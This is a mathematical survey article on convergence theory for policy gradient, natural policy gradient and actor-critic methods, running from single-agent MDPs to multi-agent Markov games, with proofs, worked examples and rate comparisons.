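# Actor-critic and natural policy gradient methods in multi-agent reinforcement learning: what carries over from the single-agent theory

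## The question and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward over time. A policy gradient method describes the agent's behaviour with adjustable numbers and repeatedly moves them in the direction that raises expected reward. Natural policy gradient and actor-critic methods refine this idea. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn at once in a shared environment, and each agent's reward depends on what the others do.

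The theory is fairly settled for one agent. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, proved that policy gradient methods reach the best policy even though the objective is not concave. Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2021), in *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, proved a first counterpart for two agents in a zero-sum game, on condition that one learns much more slowly than the other. They listed as "immediate technical extensions" linear function approximation, other policy parameterizations such as softmax, and variants based on actor-critic and natural policy gradient. They also hoped for results on games that are cooperative, have more than two players or are not zero-sum, "albeit likely for weaker solution concepts".

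The question is older than their theorem. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the theory by Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019), had already named the convergence of policy gradient methods as an open direction. The results it reported were mostly negative. In general multi-agent problems, the plain policy gradient method may avoid even local equilibria.

### One agent

A Markov decision process (MDP) has a finite set of states and a finite set of actions. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, it receives a reward $r(s,a)$, and the next state is $s'$ with probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a\mid s)$ of each action in each state. Its value is the expected sum of future rewards,

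$$V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma=0.9$ a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no value can exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, here 10, and this factor appears in most of the rates in this literature as a rough measure of how long the task is. Daskalakis and colleagues use a probability $\zeta$ that the game stops at each step instead of a discount. It plays the part of $1-\gamma$.

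The Q-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ first and following $\pi$ afterwards. The advantage $A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s)$ measures how much better that action is than the policy's average. The state visitation distribution,

$$d^\pi(s)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\Pr(s_t=s),$$

is the share of discounted time that the agent spends in state $s$.

These quantities are all that the gradient needs. In the direct parameterisation the adjustable numbers are the action probabilities themselves, and the algorithm projects them back onto valid probabilities after each step. The gradient is then

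$$\frac{\partial V^\pi}{\partial \pi(a\mid s)}=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,d^\pi(s)\,Q^\pi(s,a).$$

The policy gradient most strongly increases the probability of actions with high Q-values, and it weights each state by how often the policy visits it. A state that the policy seldom visits therefore contributes almost nothing, even if it leads to high reward.

A softmax policy avoids the projection by making $\pi(a\mid s)$ proportional to $\exp(\theta_{s,a})$, so that any real numbers $\theta$ give valid probabilities. Both forms need a parameter for every pair of state and action, which is impractical for a game like Go, which has more than $10^{360}$ states according to one estimate in Zhang and colleagues' survey. A log-linear policy replaces $\theta_{s,a}$ with a weighted sum of a few features of the state and action. This is the simplest case of function approximation, but the parameters may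 no longer be able to express the best policy.

The same change in softmax parameters can shift the action probabilities a lot at one policy and hardly at all at another. The natural policy gradient corrects for this by multiplying the gradient by the pseudo-inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the action probabilities are to the parameters. The length of a step then measures how much the action probabilities change.

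In practice the agent doesn't know its Q-values and has to estimate them. REINFORCE, the oldest of the common estimators, uses the total reward of a sampled episode as a noisy estimate. An actor-critic method learns a second function, the critic, which estimates values from experience. These estimates are then used to update the policy, called the actor.

### Several agents

In a Markov game, also called a stochastic game, all players see the state and choose actions at the same time. Player $i$ receives its own reward $r_i(s,a_1,\dots,a_n)$, and the next state depends on all players' actions. An MDP is the case $n=1$.

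Suppose that everyone except player $i$ keeps to a fixed policy. Player $i$ can then average over what the others will do, which gives a reward and a transition rule that depend on its own action alone:

$$\bar r_i(s,a_i)=\sum_{a_{-i}}\pi_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid s)\,r_i(s,a_i,a_{-i}),\qquad \bar P_i(s'\mid s,a_i)=\sum_{a_{-i}}\pi_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a_i,a_{-i}).$$

Here $a_{-i}$ and $\pi_{-i}$ are the actions and policies of all the other players. The result is an ordinary MDP. *Gradient play in stochastic games* (2021) proves that player $i$'s Q-value in the game, averaged over the others' actions, equals its Q-value in this averaged MDP, and that the gradient formula above holds with $\bar Q_i$ in place of $Q$. The averaged advantage $\bar A_i$ follows in the same way.

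So at any single moment a player in a game faces a single-agent problem, but that problem changes as the other players learn. Take a door that opens only when two players push together. While the second player pushes nine times in ten, the first faces an MDP where pushing opens the door with probability 0.9. If the second player learns to push one time in ten, that probability drops to 0.1, although the door and the rules are the same. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar, 2026) reflects this in its notation by indexing each player's induced MDP by episode. Each gradient step is correct for the MDP the player faced before the other players' simultaneous steps changed it, but the single-agent convergence proofs all assume that the MDP stays fixed.

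The averaged MDP also explains why players can learn without observing one another. A player can estimate $\bar Q_i$ from its own states, actions and rewards, because the states and rewards already reflect the others' behaviour. This approach, called independent learning, needs no central coordinator, which Yorulmaz and colleagues consider costly or infeasible where bandwidth, latency or privacy is a constraint. It also works for a learner that does not know how many other players there are or whether they are cooperative or competitive. A central learner must also handle joint actions, whose number grows exponentially with the number of players.

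Authors differ on how strict independence has to be. Daskalakis and colleagues limit each player to a small private memory, to rule out schemes where players secretly reconstruct the whole game and solve it individually, but they let the players agree beforehand on who learns slowly. They call independence without any such agreement strong independence, and their own algorithm does not meet it. Yorulmaz and colleagues also forbid shared random numbers.

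### What counts as a solution

With several players there is usually no policy that is best for everyone, so theorems aim at an equilibrium. A set of policies is a Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. The Nash gap measures the distance from that condition:

$$\max_i\Big[\max_{\pi_i'}V_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})-V_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})\Big].$$

An $\epsilon$-Nash equilibrium has a gap of at most $\epsilon$. The inner maximum is again a single-agent problem, so a deviating player gains nothing from remembering the past, as Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022) point out in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*. Every finite discounted game has an equilibrium in policies that depend only on the current state. Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2026) credit this result to work from the 1950s and 1960s in *The Complexity of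 Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games*.

Computing a Nash equilibrium is intractable in general, even when the game has a single state, which is why many results use a weaker concept, the coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE). It is defined through a mediator who draws a joint action from a known distribution and tells each player its part. The distribution is a CCE if no player does better by deciding in advance to ignore the mediator and play some policy of its own. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the mediator draws each player's action independently. In one-state games, linear programming finds a CCE efficiently. So does learning if every player has vanishing regret, meaning that its average shortfall against the best fixed action in hindsight goes to zero. The players' average play then converges to a CCE.

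The search is easier or harder depending on how the players' interests relate. Three classes of game matter here, and a one-state example of each shows the difference. In the tables the first player picks the row, the second picks the column, and each cell lists their rewards in that order.

In a **zero-sum** game one player's gain is the other's loss. In matching pennies the first player wants the coins to agree:

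| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

The only equilibrium is for both players to choose heads with probability $1/2$. If $x$ and $y$ are their probabilities of heads, the first player's gradient is $2(2y-1)$ and the second's is $-2(2x-1)$. Players who follow these gradients at equal speed circle the equilibrium. It helps that all equilibria in this class have the same value, which Lloyd Shapley proved for zero-sum Markov games in 1953.

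In a **potential** game a single function $\Phi$ records every player's gain from every deviation. Two friends want to meet, and each has a favourite place:

| | Café | Park |
|---|---|---|
| Café | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Park | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Let $\Phi$ be 1 where the friends meet, 0 where each goes to their own favourite and −1 where each goes to the other's. If one friend switches, $\Phi$ changes by exactly as much as that friend's reward. When each player climbs their own reward, they therefore jointly climb $\Phi$, and the circling disappears. But meeting at either place is an equilibrium, and the two equilibria give the friends different rewards, so there is no single value to prove convergence to.

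A Markov potential game requires the same identity to hold for whole policies and their long-run values. *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021) gives examples of games in which every state is a potential game by itself but the whole game has no potential, because actions also affect which state comes next. It also gives examples of Markov potential games in which some states are zero-sum. Games in which all players share one reward are always Markov potential games.

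A **general-sum** game carries no restriction. Shapley published one of the following type in 1964 to show that a natural learning rule can cycle for ever. The first player wants to match the second, who wants to be one number ahead:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 3 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

Suppose both players start on action 1. The second player gains 1 by moving to 2, the first gains 1 by following, and after six such moves both are back on action 1. The game therefore has no potential function, because a potential would have to rise with every move and still return to its starting value. In general, the players' gradients taken together need not be the gradient of any single function, which *Metric-Gradient Projection for Stable Multi-Agent Policy Learning* (2026) treats as the central difficulty of general-sum learning. The game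 also shows how a CCE can differ from a Nash equilibrium. In the Nash equilibrium, both players choose at random and earn 1/3 each. If a mediator instead picks evenly among the six cells that contain a reward, each player earns 1/2. A player who ignores the mediator earns only 1/3, so the mediator's distribution is a CCE, and it is better for both players than the Nash equilibrium.

### What a convergence theorem promises

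Theorems that guarantee an $\epsilon$-Nash equilibrium differ in how players obtain their gradients. Some assume that each player receives its exact gradient at every step, and the number of steps needed is the iteration complexity. In others, players estimate their gradients from play, and the amount of play needed is the sample complexity. Assuming exact gradients is a stronger assumption in a game than it looks, because a player's exact gradient depends on other players' policies, which it cannot see.

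The known bounds grow much faster with sampled gradients than with exact ones as the required accuracy increases. For Markov potential games, Leonardos and colleagues bound the number of iterations by order $1/\epsilon^2$ with exact gradients and $1/\epsilon^6$ with sampled ones. *Gradient play in stochastic games* has the same two exponents for its steps and samples, but uses a different estimation method. Ten times the accuracy therefore multiplies the exact-gradient bound by a hundred and the sampled one by a million.

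It also matters which policies the promise covers. Write $\text{gap}_t$ for the distance from equilibrium after step $t$. Cai, Farina and colleagues (2025), in *On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence*, order the possibilities by strength:

- A last-iterate guarantee bounds $\text{gap}_T$, the gap of the policies that the players hold at the end.
- A random-iterate guarantee bounds the mean of $\text{gap}_1,\dots,\text{gap}_T$, so a step picked at random is good in expectation.
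- A best-iterate guarantee bounds the smallest gap along the way. To use it, someone has to find out which step that was.

An average-iterate guarantee concerns the policy obtained by averaging all the iterates. If two players of matching pennies cycle evenly through the four cells of the payoff matrix, then at every step one of them could gain 2 by switching actions, but their averaged strategies are exactly the equilibrium. Averaging is a legitimate remedy in matrix games, but it may fail in Markov games because the argument for it relies on a convexity that the value function lacks.

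The first three go together for some algorithms, but Cai and colleagues showed that their rates can differ in two-by-two zero-sum games. They studied optimistic multiplicative weights, a method that reweights actions by exponentials of their past payoffs and counts the latest payoff twice. Over games with a fully mixed equilibrium, the gap of its best iterate shrinks at least as fast as $T^{-1/6}$. No bound on its mean gap that holds for all such games can shrink faster than $1/\log T$, and its last iterate has no uniform rate at all. This happens because in the hard games the players spend about $1/\delta$ consecutive steps far from equilibrium, where $\delta$ is a payoff difference that can be arbitrarily small.

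Last-iterate convergence is the property one would want in a deployed system because it describes what the learners actually do. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) gives a way to convert average-iterate convergence into last-iterate convergence for a large family of games, with an error of order $(\log d)/T$ in zero-sum matrix games with $d$ actions. The 2021 theorem of Daskalakis and colleagues is weaker because it bounds only the mean gap over the episodes, and only for the slower of the two players. They left open whether independent policy gradient could reach equilibrium in its last iterate, even for a game with one state and exact gradients.

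## The single-agent theory and its proof

A policy's value is not a concave function of its action probabilities, so gradient ascent could in principle stop at a bad policy. In an example from Agarwal and colleagues, an agent earns a reward $r$ only if it goes right in one state and then up in the next, so its value is $r$ times the product of the two probabilities. With both probabilities at $3/4$ the value is $9r/16$, and with both at $1/4$ it is $r/16$. If the value were concave, the policy halfway between these two would be worth at least their average, $5r/16$, but it is worth only $r/4$.

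Their theorems show that gradient ascent still reaches the best policy. The results below assume exact gradients and tabular policies, which have one parameter for each state-action pair. For policy classes that may not contain the best policy, the same work proves a slower convergence rate with extra error terms.

### From a small gradient to a good policy

The theory rests on an exact formula for the difference between two policies, the performance difference lemma. Let $V^\pi(\rho)$ be the value when the first state comes from a distribution $\rho$, and let $d^\pi_\rho$ be the visitation distribution from that start. For any policies $\pi'$ and $\pi$,

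$$V^{\pi'}(\rho)-V^{\pi}(\rho)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d^{\pi'}_\rho(s)\sum_a \pi'(a\mid s)\,A^{\pi}(s,a).$$

The right-hand side evaluates the advantages of $\pi$ at the states that $\pi'$ visits. We prove the formula by adding $\gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1})-V^\pi(s_t)$ to the reward at each time $t$ while following $\pi'$. The discounted sum of these additions telescopes to $-V^\pi(s_0)$, so the expected discounted sum of the modified rewards is the difference on the left. Given the state and action at time $t$, the expected value of the modified reward $r_t+\gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1})-V^\pi(s_t)$ is the advantage $A^\pi(s_t,a_t)$, which gives the right-hand side.

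Gradient domination follows in three steps. Let $\pi'$ be an optimal policy $\pi^\star$, and let $\mu$ be the distribution of starting states during training, which may differ from $\rho$.

1. Replace the average over the actions of $\pi^\star$ by the single best action, $\max_a A^\pi(s,a)$. This can only increase the right-hand side.
2. Replace the weights $d^{\pi^\star}_\rho(s)$ by $d^\pi_\mu(s)$, the weights that appear in the gradient. This costs at most the largest ratio between the two. The first time step alone guarantees $d^\pi_\mu(s)\ge(1-\gamma)\mu(s)$, so the ratio is at most $D/(1-\gamma)$, where $D=\max_s d^{\pi^\star}_\rho(s)/\mu(s)$ is the mismatch coefficient.
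3. The remaining sum, $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d^\pi_\mu(s)\max_a A^\pi(s,a)$, can be read off the gradient. With the direct parameterisation, it is the largest first-order gain available from moving towards any other policy $\bar\pi$.

Together these give

$$V^\star(\rho)-V^\pi(\rho)\;\le\;\frac{D}{1-\gamma}\,\max_{\bar\pi}\,(\bar\pi-\pi)^\top\nabla_\pi V^\pi(\mu).$$

If no direction gives a first-order gain, the policy is optimal, so the objective's non-concavity does not create suboptimal stationary points.

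The bound is useless if $D$ is infinite, and Agarwal and colleagues show that the gradient can then be tiny even when the policy is far from optimal. In their example, an agent has to walk through a chain of $H$ states to reach the only reward. It always starts at the beginning, and in each state one action moves it forward and three move it back. With $\gamma=H/(H+1)$, the gradient has norm at most $3^{-H/4}$ for any policy that gives every action positive probability but steps forward with probability below $1/4$ in every state. At $H=600$ the norm is below $10^{-71}$, although the policy's value is at least 75 short of the best. Starting the training episodes all along the chain solves the problem, since $D$ is at most the number of states when $\mu$ is uniform.

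### Gradient ascent with probabilities and with softmax

For projected gradient ascent, the rest of the proof is standard optimisation. The gradient is Lipschitz with constant $2\gamma|\mathcal A|/(1-\gamma)^3$, where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions. With a step size equal to the inverse of this constant, the first-order gain falls below any threshold $\epsilon > 0$ within $O(1/\epsilon^2)$ steps. Gradient domination then implies that the optimality gap is also small. The theorem bounds this gap for the best iterate.

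Softmax parameters break this argument. Their gradient is

$$\frac{\partial V^{\pi}(\mu)}{\partial\theta_{s,a}}=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,d^{\pi}_\mu(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)\,A^{\pi}(s,a),$$

with an extra factor $\pi(a\mid s)$. An excellent action that the policy almost never takes therefore contributes almost nothing, and every nearly deterministic policy has a gradient close to zero, whether it is good or bad. Agarwal and colleagues still prove that softmax gradient ascent converges to the best value in every state, if $\mu$ gives every state positive probability and $\eta\le(1-\gamma)^3/8$. But the theorem is only asymptotic. With small enough steps the value of each state never falls, so it has a limit. If some action were still better than that limit, the parameters of the actions that hold the probability would have to add up to infinity, while their gradients would eventually add up to less than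 zero. This contradiction says nothing about how long convergence takes.

To get a finite rate, they add a log barrier to the objective:

$$L_\lambda(\theta)=V^{\pi}(\mu)+\frac{\lambda}{|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|}\sum_{s,a}\log\pi(a\mid s).$$

The barrier contributes $\frac{\lambda}{|\mathcal S|}\big(\frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}-\pi(a\mid s)\big)$ to the gradient, which pushes up any action whose probability is below average. If the whole gradient has norm at most $\lambda/(2|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|)$, every action with positive advantage must have probability at least $1/(2|\mathcal A|)$. Otherwise the barrier term alone would exceed that bound, and the positive advantage would only add to it. The factor $\pi(a\mid s)$ that multiplies the advantage in the policy gradient is then no longer small, so a small gradient again implies small advantages. By the performance difference lemma, the optimality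 gap is at most $2\lambda D/(1-\gamma)$, and the algorithm sets $\lambda$ in proportion to the accuracy it needs. Analyses of games also use this barrier.

The table gives the number of steps that are enough to reach a gap of $\epsilon$. The last column evaluates the bounds for a task with 100 states, 4 actions, $\gamma=0.9$, $D=10$ and $\epsilon=0.1$.

| Method | Sufficient number of steps | Example |
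|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient ascent | $64\gamma\lvert\mathcal S\rvert\lvert\mathcal A\rvert D^2/((1-\gamma)^6\epsilon^2)$ | $2.3\times10^{14}$ |
| Softmax gradient ascent | converges, no finite bound | – |
| Softmax with log barrier | $320\lvert\mathcal S\rvert^2\lvert\mathcal A\rvert^2D^2/((1-\gamma)^6\epsilon^2)$ | $5.1\times10^{17}$ |
| Natural policy gradient, softmax | $2/((1-\gamma)^2\epsilon)$ | 2,000 |

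The bound for the natural policy gradient (NPG) does not involve the number of states, the number of actions or the mismatch coefficient.

### Natural policy gradient as multiplicative weights

The reason is a cancellation between the gradient and the Fisher information matrix,

$$F=\sum_s d^\pi(s)\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(a\mid s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(a\mid s)^\top .$$

For a softmax policy, the derivative of $\log\pi(a\mid s)$ with respect to $\theta_{s,b}$ is $1-\pi(b\mid s)$ if $b=a$ and $-\pi(b\mid s)$ otherwise. Parameters of other states have no effect, so the matrix splits into one block per state, $d^\pi(s)\big(\mathrm{diag}(\pi_s)-\pi_s\pi_s^\top\big)$, where $\pi_s$ is the vector of action probabilities in state $s$. To find the natural gradient direction $x$, set the block times $x$ equal to the gradient in that state:

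$$d^\pi(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)\Big(x_a-\sum_b\pi(b\mid s)\,x_b\Big)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,d^\pi(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)\,A^\pi(s,a).$$

The factor $d^\pi(s)\pi(a\mid s)$ is on both sides and cancels. Since a policy's average advantage is zero, $x_a=A^\pi(s,a)/(1-\gamma)$ solves the equation. Any other solution adds the same constant to every action in the state, which does not change the softmax probabilities. So each step adds $\frac{\eta}{1-\gamma}A_t(s,a)$ to the parameters, and the policy becomes

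$$\pi_{t+1}(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi_t(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\big(\eta A_t(s,a)/(1-\gamma)\big)}{Z_t(s)},$$

where $Z_t(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the multiplicative weights method, a classical algorithm for repeated decisions, run separately in every state with the advantages as payoffs. Q-values would give the same policy, because they differ from advantages by a constant in each state.

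The update no longer depends on how often the policy visits a state, so the policy improves as fast at the far end of the chain as at the first state. This requires exact advantages in every reachable state. An agent that estimates advantages from sampled data has few observations of the states it seldom visits, and dividing by $d^\pi(s)$ magnifies the noise in those estimates as well as the signal, so exploration becomes a problem again.

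### The proof of the 1/T rate

Agarwal and colleagues prove that NPG, started from the uniform policy with any constant step size $\eta>0$, satisfies

$$V^\star(\rho)-V_T(\rho)\le\frac{\log|\mathcal A|}{\eta T}+\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2T}$$

after $T$ steps. With $\eta\ge(1-\gamma)^2\log|\mathcal A|$ the first term is no larger than the second, which gives the $2/((1-\gamma)^2\epsilon)$ steps in the table. The proof begins by taking logarithms in the update rule:

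$$\frac{\eta}{1-\gamma}A_t(s,a)=\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(a\mid s)}{\pi_t(a\mid s)}+\log Z_t(s).$$

An action's advantage is the change in its log-probability plus a term that is the same for all actions in the state. The proof substitutes this expression into the performance difference lemma twice, for two different pairs of policies.

**Fixed comparator.** The first pair is the optimal policy $\pi^\star$ and the current policy $\pi_t$. Let $d^\star$ be the visitation distribution of $\pi^\star$ from $\rho$. The KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)=\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$ measures how far a distribution $q$ is from $p$. Averaging the change in log-probability over the actions of $\pi^\star$ gives a difference of two such divergences, so

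$$V^\star(\rho)-V_t(\rho)=\frac1\eta\sum_s d^\star(s)\Big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\star_s\|\pi_{t,s})-\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\star_s\|\pi_{t+1,s})+\log Z_t(s)\Big].$$

The first two terms measure how much closer the policy gets to $\pi^\star$ in one step. Summed over all steps, they telescope to at most the initial divergence, which is at most $\log|\mathcal A|$ if the initial policy is uniform. The sum telescopes because $\pi^\star$ and the weights $d^\star$ are the same at every step.

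**Guaranteed improvement.** The terms $\log Z_t(s)$ do not telescope by themselves. They are never negative, by Jensen's inequality, because the average advantage is zero. To bound them from above, the proof applies the lemma to the new policy $\pi_{t+1}$ and the old policy $\pi_t$. From any starting distribution $\nu$,

$$V_{t+1}(\nu)-V_t(\nu)=\frac1\eta\sum_s d^{\pi_{t+1}}_\nu(s)\Big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{t+1,s}\|\pi_{t,s})+\log Z_t(s)\Big]\ge\frac{1-\gamma}{\eta}\sum_s\nu(s)\log Z_t(s).$$

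The inequality drops the divergence, which is never negative, and uses $d^{\pi_{t+1}}_\nu(s)\ge(1-\gamma)\nu(s)$ again. It shows that no step lowers the value of any state. It also shows, with $\nu=d^\star$, that the log-normaliser in the comparator equation is paid for by a rise in value:

$$\frac1\eta\sum_s d^\star(s)\log Z_t(s)\le\frac{V_{t+1}(d^\star)-V_t(d^\star)}{1-\gamma}.$$

These rises telescope too. Their sum is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, because no value can exceed that.

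Summing the comparator equation over $t=0,\dots,T-1$ bounds the total gap by $\frac{\log|\mathcal A|}{\eta}+\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}$, and dividing by $T$ bounds the mean gap. Since the value never falls, the last policy's gap is at most the mean gap, so the theorem holds for the last iterate.

It is useful to know what is left without guaranteed improvement. The advantages in a state span a range of at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, so Hoeffding's lemma gives $\log Z_t(s)\le\eta^2/(8(1-\gamma)^4)$ whether or not the value rises. The mean gap is then at most

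$$\frac{\log|\mathcal A|}{\eta T}+\frac{\eta}{8(1-\gamma)^4}.$$

With the best choice of $\eta$, this bound is of order $1/\sqrt T$ instead of $1/T$, and it does not cover the last iterate. The weaker argument also works when the rewards change from step to step, as long as the transitions do not, and the comparator can then be any fixed policy. Agarwal and colleagues took the comparator idea from earlier work on changing MDPs.

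In a game, both ingredients of the proof can fail. The other players' learning changes the transitions as well as the rewards, so the weights $d^\star$ can change between steps. A player's value can also fall after a step that would have raised it if the other players had kept their policies fixed.

### A one-state example

One example has a single state, two actions with rewards 1 and 0, $\gamma=0$ and $\eta=1$. If the better action has probability $p$, its advantage is $1-p$ and the other action's is $-p$. These advantages differ by 1, so each step multiplies the odds $p/(1-p)$ by $e\approx2.718$. After $t$ steps from a uniform policy, $p_t=1/(1+e^{-t})$. The optimal policy always takes the better action, so its divergence from the current policy is $-\log p_t$. The table shows the quantities in the proof.

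| Step $t$ | Probability $p_t$ | Gap $1-p_t$ | Fall in divergence | $\log Z_t$ | Rise in value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.380 | 0.120 | 0.231 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.186 | 0.083 | 0.150 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.078 | 0.041 | 0.072 |

In each row, the gap equals the fall in divergence plus $\log Z_t$, as the comparator equation requires, and $\log Z_t$ is smaller than the rise in value.

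The theorem's bound here is $(\log2+1)/T\approx1.69/T$. After two steps the bound is 0.85 and the true gap is 0.119. After ten steps the bound is 0.17 and the true gap is about 0.00005. The bound is loose here because the two rewards are far apart. If they differ by only $\Delta$, the gap after $T$ steps is $\Delta/(1+e^{\eta\Delta T})$, which is about $0.27/(\eta T)$ when $\Delta=1/(\eta T)$. So for every $T$ there is a problem on which a constant step size does no better than order $1/T$. The survey *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (Cen and Chi, 2023) reaches the same conclusion for MDPs from a published lower bound.

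Ordinary softmax gradient ascent is slower on the same problem. With $\eta=1$, the probability $p$ of the optimal action goes from 0.5 to 0.622 to 0.725, and the gap to the optimum later shrinks like $1/(2t)$. The update contains the factor $p(1-p)$, so it gets smaller as the policy approaches the optimum. The NPG update has no such factor, and its gap shrinks exponentially.

### What later work settled

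The $1/\epsilon^2$ dependence in the bound for projected gradient ascent was an artifact of the proof. Cen and Chi report an improved bound of order $|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|D^2/((1-\gamma)^5\epsilon)$. According to the literature review in *Policy Mirror Descent with Temporal Difference Learning* (2025), a later analysis obtains the $1/\epsilon$ dependence with any constant step size.

Softmax gradient ascent turned out to have a finite rate that can be extremely slow. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, proved that its gap after $t$ steps is at most

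$$\frac{16|\mathcal S|}{c^2(1-\gamma)^6\,t}\,\Big\|\frac{d^{\pi^\star}_\mu}{\mu}\Big\|_\infty^2\Big\|\frac1\mu\Big\|_\infty ,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest entry and $c$ is the smallest probability that the algorithm ever gives to an optimal action in any state. They also proved that the $1/t$ cannot be improved, and that the condition on $\mu$ is needed in general. If every state leads only back to itself and $\mu$ leaves one out, that state's gradient is zero for ever.

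The constant $c$ depends on the algorithm's path and can be tiny. Mei and colleagues ran the method on a single state with three actions worth 1, 0.9 and 0.1. From initial probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, it was close to optimal after 100 steps. When they swapped the first two probabilities, it needed more than 7,000 steps just to get away from the second-best action. At the start, both good actions are much better than average, and the more probable one gains probability faster. Once it dominates, the best action is only 0.1 better than average and has little probability, so its gradient is very small. By the multiplicative-weights formula, NPG with the same start and the same step size of $2/5$ would multiply the odds of the best action against the second-best by $e^{0.04}$ per step, bringing the best action to 99% in about 160 steps.

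Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, showed how bad this can get with many states. For any $\gamma>0.96$ and a large enough number of states, they constructed an MDP on which softmax gradient ascent needs at least

$$\frac{c_1}{\eta}\,|\mathcal S|^{2^{c_2/(1-\gamma)}}$$

steps to bring the average gap down to 0.07, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are universal constants. The MDP has at most three actions per state. The gradients are exact, the initial policy is uniform, and so is the starting distribution, so poor coverage is not to blame. The key states form a chain of length about $1/(1-\gamma)$. Up to constants, each takes at least as long to converge as the state two places before it, raised to the power 1.5. If one state takes a thousand steps, the next in that sequence takes about 32,000 and the one after that more than five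 million. Agarwal and colleagues had conjectured that the rate was exponentially slow. The lower bound also shows that NPG's advantage is real, which a comparison of upper bounds could not establish. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a tutorial, still presents the asymptotic theorem and this lower bound side by side.

Two changes make NPG itself faster, and both give a linear rate, so each step multiplies the error by a fixed factor below one. One is to add $\tau$ times the policy's entropy to the reward. Cen and Chi bound the error in values that include this entropy bonus, for any constant step size $\eta\le(1-\gamma)/\tau$. After the first step the error in every state is at most $15(1+\tau\log|\mathcal A|)/(1-\gamma)$, and each further step multiplies this bound by $1-\eta\tau$, which equals $\gamma$ at the largest permitted step size. The bonus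 also shifts the optimum, which lowers the ordinary value by at most $\tau\log|\mathcal A|/(1-\gamma)$. In the task from the first table, allowing 0.05 for this loss and 0.05 for the remaining error gives a total of 78 steps, compared with 2,000 without entropy. Mei and colleagues also proved a linear rate for entropy-regularised softmax gradient ascent, though again with a constant that depends on the smallest probability along the way. *Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs* (2026) extends linear convergence to policies built from features.

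The other change is to let the step size grow. A very large step puts almost all probability on the action with the highest Q-value, so the update approaches classical policy iteration, whose error shrinks by at least a factor $\gamma$ per iteration. Li and Wei (2026), in *On the Policy Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent Methods*, credit earlier work with proving a linear rate for geometrically growing step sizes and the factor $\gamma$ for step sizes adapted to the current policy.

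Li and Wei study whether the policies converge as well as the values, which convergence of the values does not guarantee when several policies are optimal. They analyse policy mirror descent, a family of methods that choose new probabilities $p$ in each state to maximise $\eta\sum_a p(a)Q_t(s,a)$ minus a penalty for moving away from the old ones. With the KL divergence as the penalty, the method is NPG. They prove that for a broad class of penalties the policies converge to a single optimal policy at any constant step size. With squared Euclidean distance, the policies reach it after finitely many steps. NPG does not reach its limit in finitely many steps, because its updates keep every probability positive. Once NPG is close to the limit, its error falls roughly like $e^{-\eta\Delta k}$ after $k$ steps, where $\Delta$ is the smallest amount by which an optimal action is better than a suboptimal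 one and their $\eta$ includes the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$. The one-state example, where $\Delta=1$, has exactly this rate.

Other recent work removes the discount, which matters because every bound above becomes infinite as $\gamma$ approaches 1. For long-run average reward, earlier analyses of NPG had a rate of $1/T$, and *Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs* (2026) proves a linear rate for policy mirror descent. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) proves a linear rate for NPG with growing step sizes when the agent maximises an undiscounted sum of rewards. That rate does not depend on the number of states or actions, but choosing the step sizes requires knowing a mismatch coefficient in advance. *Finite-Time Analysis of the Natural Policy Gradient in Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2026)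 covers tasks that end after a fixed number of time steps.

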